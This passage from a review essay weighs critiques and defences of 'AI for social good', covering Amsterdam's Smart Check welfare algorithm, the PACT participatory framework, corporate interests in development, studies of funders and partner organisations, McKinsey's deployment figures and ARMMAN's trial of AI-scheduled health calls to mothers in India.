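Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, is more sceptical. In July 2025 she gave a keynote called "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism" at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. In Digital Watch's transcript, she compares using today's AI on complex historical and political problems to "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace". Her best example is Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to assess welfare applications. After years of scandal over such systems in the Netherlands, the city left out names, ages, nationalities and postcodes, used only 15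 criteria and invited outside criticism. Birhane says that the city "did everything right" and still had to halt the project.

Smart Check is a difficult case for Floridi and colleagues, because Amsterdam had followed much of their advice and the algorithm still performed badly. It is weaker evidence that no such system can work. Incremental deployment is meant to find such failures early, and Amsterdam stopped when its tests found one.

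In *AI for Good*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Birhane (2026) says that ending hunger or widening access to education takes political will and negotiation, and that technology does not solve such problems. She would be "in favor of abandoning the term entirely". But she praises small community organisations that use technology to help people learn or to advance science, and never call their work AI for social good. In an earlier interview, *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), she suggested building tools that help people resettle after prison instead of tools that predict reoffending.

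Birhane rejects the label and large general-purpose models, but not every use of AI. Her position is closer to the defenders' than it sounds, since Floridi and colleagues also doubt that AI will solve any entrenched social problem by itself. She wants governments to demand evidence before they believe claims of benefit. The same standard should apply to the small projects she praises, but she names none of them in the 2026 interview.

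### Letting communities decide

Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, reply to the charges of vagueness and solutionism. They are computer scientists and a philosopher at Harvard who have done AI4SG work. They think no fixed set of rules can determine whether a project is good, so the people who will live with it should decide. Like Moore, they use the capability approach, but they ask communities to choose which capabilities matter. They call their framework PACT, for Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies.

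In a PACT project, the researchers and their first partners, often charities, would begin by listing every group the project might affect. They would invite at least one member of each group to be a partner or join an advisory panel, and compensate them for their time. Everyone would agree at the start on the likely benefits and risks, and community representatives would have the power to end the project. The panel would then discuss what people want to be able to do, giving priority to the most vulnerable and to "fertile" capabilities that lead to others, such as reading, which also helps people find work. The team would design a system only after this discussion, then introduce it in stages and ask the community throughout whether it was working.

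Bondi and colleagues prefer discussion to voting because a majority may harm everyone else. For instance, most people in a town might vote for a polluting factory by the river, but the people living at the site would suffer. Bondi and colleagues hope that moderated discussion will lead to decisions that everyone can reasonably accept, and point to vTaiwan, a Taiwanese programme that uses an online platform to find common ground on new laws.

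They acknowledge that problems remain. The members of a panel may disagree, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few basic conditions of fairness. Researchers also have no settled way of measuring capabilities. A field trial can take months or years, while a conventional set of experiments can take a week, and the extra time earns a doctoral student little extra credit.

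Finding the right people is hard too. Some of the team helped organise workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, which they say revealed needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. They list health officials, charities, researchers and experts from medicine and industry as participants, but do not mention patients.

The idea that communities define the good also contains a tension. Bondi and colleagues rule out sacrificing anyone's basic entitlements for the general welfare, even if most of the community would like to, so they have already settled part of the definition. That seems right, and Green asks researchers to state commitments of this kind. Bondi and colleagues also imagine a community that finds elephant hunting acceptable, working with designers who want to stop poaching. They suggest more discussion and, if that fails, ending the project. This respects the community, but conservationists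 would say that the elephants also had a stake in the decision.

### Corporate interest

Iazzolino and Stremlau (2024), in *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development*, argue that large technology firms use AI4SG to get into development policy. They say the firms offer to help with the development goals and thereby become hard to replace as go-betweens for governments and citizens, which lets them collect rents (income from controlling something others depend on). Meanwhile, political choices about development start to look like technical ones.

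Their evidence comes from more than 30 interviews between 2017 and 2022 with donors, officials, aid workers and company staff, mostly about Africa. Some interviewees were candid about the companies' motives. The Danish Refugee Council worked with IBM to forecast where people would flee in Myanmar and Afghanistan, and a project manager recalled that IBM took part partly to learn how to improve its model. An executive at another company said it extended internet access partly to provide "a more stable platform to access their services".

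The clearest account of the strategy came from someone who had worked for a large technology company in East Africa. This person said that hardly any government would refuse free help with flood forecasting, and that the forecasts then become "an entry point" for selling cloud services. But the interviewee was describing how such a deal could go, and attributed the worry about dependence to civil society groups. Iazzolino and Stremlau do not trace a particular flood model to a later contract. They acknowledge that such arrangements are often hard to see, and they call for more research.

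One of their cases even suggests that firms can fail to gain access. Under Project Lucy, which IBM unveiled in Nairobi in 2014, researchers considered using face recognition to record school attendance. The idea ran into trouble before the pilot began. Pupils were reluctant, the equipment was unreliable, and school leaders opposed the scanners because their funding depended on pupil numbers. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what companies want from AI4SG, but weaker evidence of how often they get it.

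Birhane's keynote led to a more public dispute over corporate influence. She told Goudarzi that, hours before she spoke, the organisers asked her to remove references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data, and another with company logos under a call for "no AI for war crimes". She said she kept the logos and cut the rest. The interview includes no reply from the organisers. She also complained that the summit judged itself by attendance, sponsorship and the number of apps rather than by whether anyone's life had improved. According to Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025), the summit's leaders did celebrate more than 11,000 participants. They also highlighted inventions such as software that estimates glucose levels from a person's voice, which could help people with diabetes in poor areas if it works.

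The defenders argue that AI can do real good when researchers choose their partners and problems carefully. Nenad Tomašev of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and colleagues from universities, companies and charities made this case in *Nature Communications* in 2020 and offered ten guidelines for AI4SG partnerships. These include keeping expectations realistic, using simple methods where they are enough, checking for ethical and human rights problems at every stage, and building long-term relationships with people who know the field. The group knew of the criticism, since one member, Shakir Mohamed, also co-wrote a paper that year on how AI can repeat colonial patterns of exploitation.

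Their guidelines deal with much of Latonero's criticism but less with the commercial motive. A flood model can be accurate, welcome and the product of a long partnership, and still leave a ministry dependent on one supplier. But a family that escapes a flood in time is no worse off if the company also hoped to sell cloud storage. A government could try to keep the benefit and limit the dependence, for example by insisting on the right to run the model elsewhere.

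### Rename, define, share control or reject

These critics agree with Green that a worthy subject does not make a project good, and the defenders could accept that too. They differ over the remedy. Moore's new name, "not bad", would be easy to adopt, but a team could still build a gang-crime classifier under it. Floridi and colleagues accept that AI is sometimes the wrong tool, but most of their advice is about building it well. Green wants researchers to compare AI with other reforms before they build it.

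Bondi and colleagues are closest to Green, because they would let the people affected stop a project. But a neighbourhood panel worried about shootings might want the classifier. Under PACT, the researchers would then have to give special weight to the young men the police were most likely to suspect. Green would probably oppose the classifier whatever the panel decided, since he judges such projects by whether they reduce oppression.

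Birhane would drop the label and keep large technology companies at a distance, while Green puts more hope in changing how data scientists think. Green's call for a theory of change is less useful against the problem that Iazzolino and Stremlau describe, because a company that offers flood forecasts to sell cloud services already knows what change it wants.

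## Studies of projects, funders and partner organisations

Critics and defenders of AI4SG have mostly argued from single cases, such as the gang-crime classifier and Smart Check. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out how typical such cases are by categorising papers, reading funding calls and interviewing people who worked on projects. Trials that measure whether a project helped anyone are rarer.

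### Published papers

A year before Green's talk, Bettina Berendt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven, published *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018). It sets out four questions for researchers who want to do good with AI: what the problem is, who defines it, what role knowledge plays, and what side effects there might be. Berendt illustrates the first question with seven versions of "the drug problem". In one version the problem is that people sell drugs, in another that users die early, and in a third that there aren't enough drugs available. A city that worries most about deaths might hand out naloxone, which can reverse an overdose, while one that worries most about dealers might send out more patrols and buy software that picks the routes from past arrests. Officers would then return to where police have made arrests before, which may not be where people use the most drugs.

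Berendt examined 99 contributions to recent conferences on AI or data science for good, and concluded that the four questions "do not get asked sufficiently in practice". This supports Green's first claim with a much wider sample than his own. But Berendt calls the study exploratory, and readers may disagree about how much questioning is sufficient. Some authors may also have discussed the problem at length with a charity but left this out of a short paper.

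Berendt also looked at how four leading initiatives described "good". Their organisers mostly cited a project's subject, as Moore later complained, or its partner, usually a charity or a government. The people meant to benefit generally don't pay for the software, so no market price shows what it is worth to them. Unlike a company, which will lose its customers if its app is useless, an AI4SG team can carry on with a useless model for as long as its funder is happy.

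In a more recent study, *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) collected 112 papers published between 2015 and 2026 on AI agents for social good. These agents plan, monitor or act over time instead of making a single prediction. Two language models labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and one of the researchers labelled 50 of them by hand. The team also checked all 112 abstracts by hand to see whether they gave a location.

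Most of the papers (82, or 73 per cent) did not specify a scope, and another 16 claimed a global or very broad one. The researchers say that 14, or one in eight, named a particular country, city or population, but their table adds up to nine.

Papers on social and institutional goals, such as justice, work and education, were the vaguest. Only 13 per cent gave any location, compared with 37 to 40 per cent of papers on health, poverty or the environment. Yet location probably matters most for these goals. For example, an agent that helps officials decide whom to investigate for fraud could be useful under one government but dangerous under another.

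Only 28 papers (25 per cent) reported any test or real use, and five of those were field deployments. The share was about the same for papers from before 2023, so the novelty of agents built on language models probably doesn't explain why it is so low.

The study has two main weaknesses. An abstract can leave out a place that the paper discusses in detail. Nemkova and colleagues also used Moore's domain definition as a search filter, including any paper whose subject was "plausibly connected" to social good, so the sample may include researchers who never claimed the label.

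Neither study shows whether authors define "good" more often than they did in 2019. Green gave examples rather than a count, so there is no baseline, and Nemkova and colleagues did not record definitions. However, the missing places suggest that many authors still describe the good they hope to do in very general terms.

### What funders ask for

If authors are vague, funders may be part of the reason. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) analysed 35 documents from 23 funders, including technology companies, foundations and government agencies in English-speaking countries. The 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements together represented about $410 million.

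Most of the funders wanted to use AI on problems too large for any single project to solve, especially in public health and development. Several wrote as if AI was bound to help, and said little about where or for whom. Others chose narrower problems and acknowledged risks as well as benefits. Funders often asked for technical products, such as models or software, though some also wanted evidence that communities had benefited.

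That choice of outcome makes Green's advice hard to follow. A team with a grant for software would have nothing to deliver if it correctly concluded that the charity needed two more caseworkers instead.

In their funding calls, funders widely encouraged teams to work across disciplines but gave communities little power. With a few exceptions, they expected teams to consult local people late in a project, often when putting a system into use, and did not expect those people to change what the project was about. Under the PACT proposal, by contrast, a community could end a project.

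The documents are good evidence of what funders wanted but weaker evidence of what teams did, because a team can consult more people than its funder requires. Lin and colleagues also rated the documents on a scale from "techno-centric" to "balanced", which they drew from earlier research on technology projects in poor communities. Readers who doubt that research will give less weight to a funder's position on the scale.

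Grants also tend to be small. Bankhwal, Bisht and colleagues (2024), in McKinsey's *AI for social good*, examined 1,159 foundation grants for AI work on the development goals between 2018 and 2023, mostly from American foundations. Of these, 55 per cent were for $250,000 or less, which might pay for a pilot but probably not for years of maintenance. Only 10 per cent went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

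### What partner organisations got

For an earlier study of partner organisations, *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, international bodies and government agencies about 14 AI4SG projects. Many had expected a working product, but only two of the projects had been deployed.

One interviewee's organisation submitted several ideas to a technology company offering a grant. The company chose one that was not the organisation's priority and provided three months of help from a student research team. The students built a language model for analysing policy documents and published a paper about it. Nobody used the model, because the funding had run out. Another interviewee, who worked on a platform for humanitarian data, described building it "for the funder with all the things the funder wants to see in it", and warned that such a product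 may never work in the field.

These accounts fit the charge that AI4SG serves researchers and donors better than it serves communities. But the partner organisations had mixed motives too. Some wanted a famous university's name to help with their next funding application. Others valued what they learned, even from a model that nobody used. Interviewees generally still believed in their projects after the goals had shrunk. One organisation avoided the problem by hiring a company to build software for tracking misinformation, which gave it more control over the result.

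Lin and colleagues wrote to 50 organisations and 14 replied, so two deployments out of 14 is not a reliable estimate of the deployment rate across the field. They found the organisations through public websites and reports, and suspect that this favoured projects with more money or better results. But some projects were still running and may have reached deployment later. The interviewees were staff, so the study provides little evidence about whether the farmers or refugees they served were better off.

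Organisations sometimes choose not to use AI. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, interviewed 15 technology specialists and leaders, 11 of them from environmental organisations. The interviewees' organisations mostly used AI for writing and data analysis, and confined it to closely supervised pilots where mistakes could damage their main work. They were held back by a lack of data and expertise, and also by worries about neutrality, energy use and the trust of the people they serve. A low rate of deployment can therefore be partly due to sensible decisions not to use AI.

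### The researchers' side

For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers who build these systems, 21 of them based in the United States, and also drew on their own experience. Several interviewees said, as Green had, that such work earns little credit in an academic career. One researcher used to "smuggle" social projects into technical conferences by presenting them as applications of a new method, and put effort into improving the method in ways that "were not that useful".

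Other projects failed for more ordinary reasons. One team spent about six months working out what data its partner had before learning that the partner had never collected the data the project needed. In another case, a senior official was enthusiastic about using AI against poachers, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and better guns. The rangers had no training in the social study of technology, but they made the sort of comparison Green asks for.

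Majumdar and colleagues list 38 projects and mark 23 as deployed, a far higher share than the two in 14 reported by the partner organisations. Part of the difference comes from sampling, since Majumdar's team looked for experienced researchers with successful collaborations and began each interview with a published project. The two groups may also mean different things by "deployed". The list counts a project to prevent HIV among homeless young people as deployed, but the researcher who discussed it said that a team of social workers with its own funding had supplied the labour at drop-in centres. The same researcher described a partner that wanted an intervention to continue but could not provide it alone.

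A project can also be in full use and still be the kind Green objects to. The list includes software that schedules patrols on the Los Angeles Metro, which improved results against fare evasion when used in the field. Whether that is a social good depends on whether one thinks first of the transit agency's budget or of passengers who can't afford a ticket. Majumdar and colleagues define the field as work designed with affected communities that puts equity first, and it is not obvious how the patrols fit that definition.

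### Where the 72 per cent comes from

Majumdar and colleagues open by saying that 72 per cent of projects never leave research and development, citing a McKinsey report. According to McKinsey's summary of the report, the figure comes from a survey of about 60 experts from 48 organisations, 72 per cent of whom agreed that most efforts so far had focused on research and innovation rather than adoption and scaling. It therefore reflects the impression of roughly 43 people, not a count of projects. They could all be right whether 51 per cent or 95 per cent of projects had stalled.

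In the same report, McKinsey lists about 600 "use cases" for AI and found at least one deployment for 492 of them, or 82 per cent. A use case is a type of problem, such as detecting crop disease, so this is not the share of projects that were deployed. If a hundred teams built crop-disease detectors and farmers used only one, that use case would still count as deployed. Majumdar and colleagues also confuse use cases with projects when they write that the number of projects grew from 170 to over 600, since both figures count use cases.

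McKinsey's own *From job placement to disaster relief* restates the 82 per cent as a share of "AI solutions" that have been deployed, and adds that most are still in early pilot phases. Neither percentage can settle the argument between critics and defenders. To get a real rate, someone would have to list all the projects that began in a given year and check on them several years later.

### Calls to mothers in India

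Deployment shows only that somebody used a system. The best evidence that a system has helped comes from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Its mMitra programme has reached about 3.6 million women, but around 40 per cent drop out before giving birth. Health workers can phone some women and encourage them to keep listening, but they don't have time to phone everyone.

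ARMMAN and Google Research India built a model to choose which women to call. It is a restless multi-armed bandit, a method for dividing a limited resource among many cases that keep changing whether or not they receive any of it. The model uses past data to estimate how much difference a call would make to each woman. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 5 to 10 per cent, and another's from 30 to 60 per cent. A health worker with time for one call might choose the first woman because she is more likely to drop out, but the model would choose the second because a call would raise her chance of listening by 30 percentage points rather than 5.

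In a 2022 study, Aditya Mate and colleagues tested the model on 23,003 women over seven weeks. One group received only the automated messages. In a second group, health workers phoned women in turn, and in a third they phoned the women the model selected. Listening fell in all three groups, but compared with making no calls, phoning the women the model selected reduced the total loss by 32 per cent, while phoning women in turn reduced it by 5 per cent.

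The model's advantage over calling in turn was about 28 per cent, not the 32 per cent McKinsey gives, and it was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This is still the more interesting comparison, because it separates the benefit of choosing well whom to call from the benefit of making calls at all.

Listening to health messages does not necessarily make women healthier. McKinsey notes that mMitra's messages are associated with better outcomes, such as more women taking iron supplements, but women who listen may have been more careful about their health to begin with. In *Beyond Listenership* (2025), Arpan Dasgupta and colleagues found that the AI-scheduled calls led more women to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth and improved women's knowledge of important health topics. These results come from surveys, not records of illness or death, so they show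 better habits and probably some benefit to health.

This trial shows that AI4SG can help, but not how often it does, since few projects have had a similar trial. People who helped build the system also ran the study.

The trial also leaves part of Green's first claim unrefuted. A model optimised for the largest total gain in listening may pass over the women who are hardest to reach. Someone has to decide whether "good" means the most listeners or the most help for those who are worst off, and that decision can't be derived from the data.

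Green's second claim is harder still to test this way. Suppose a state government saw that the phone programme was working and hired fewer nurses as a result. Women in all three groups would lose the same nurses, so comparing the groups would not reveal the loss. The researchers also took the health workers' limited time as given and asked how best to use it. They did not ask whether a campaign for more health workers would have done more for the same mothers, and they could not have answered that question with a seven-week trial.

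There is no evidence that the programme has had any such effect, and a government might just as easily take its success as a reason to spend more on mothers. Researchers would have to compare districts or states over several years to find out, and they could face the same problem as with the bail reforms, where several things changed at once.
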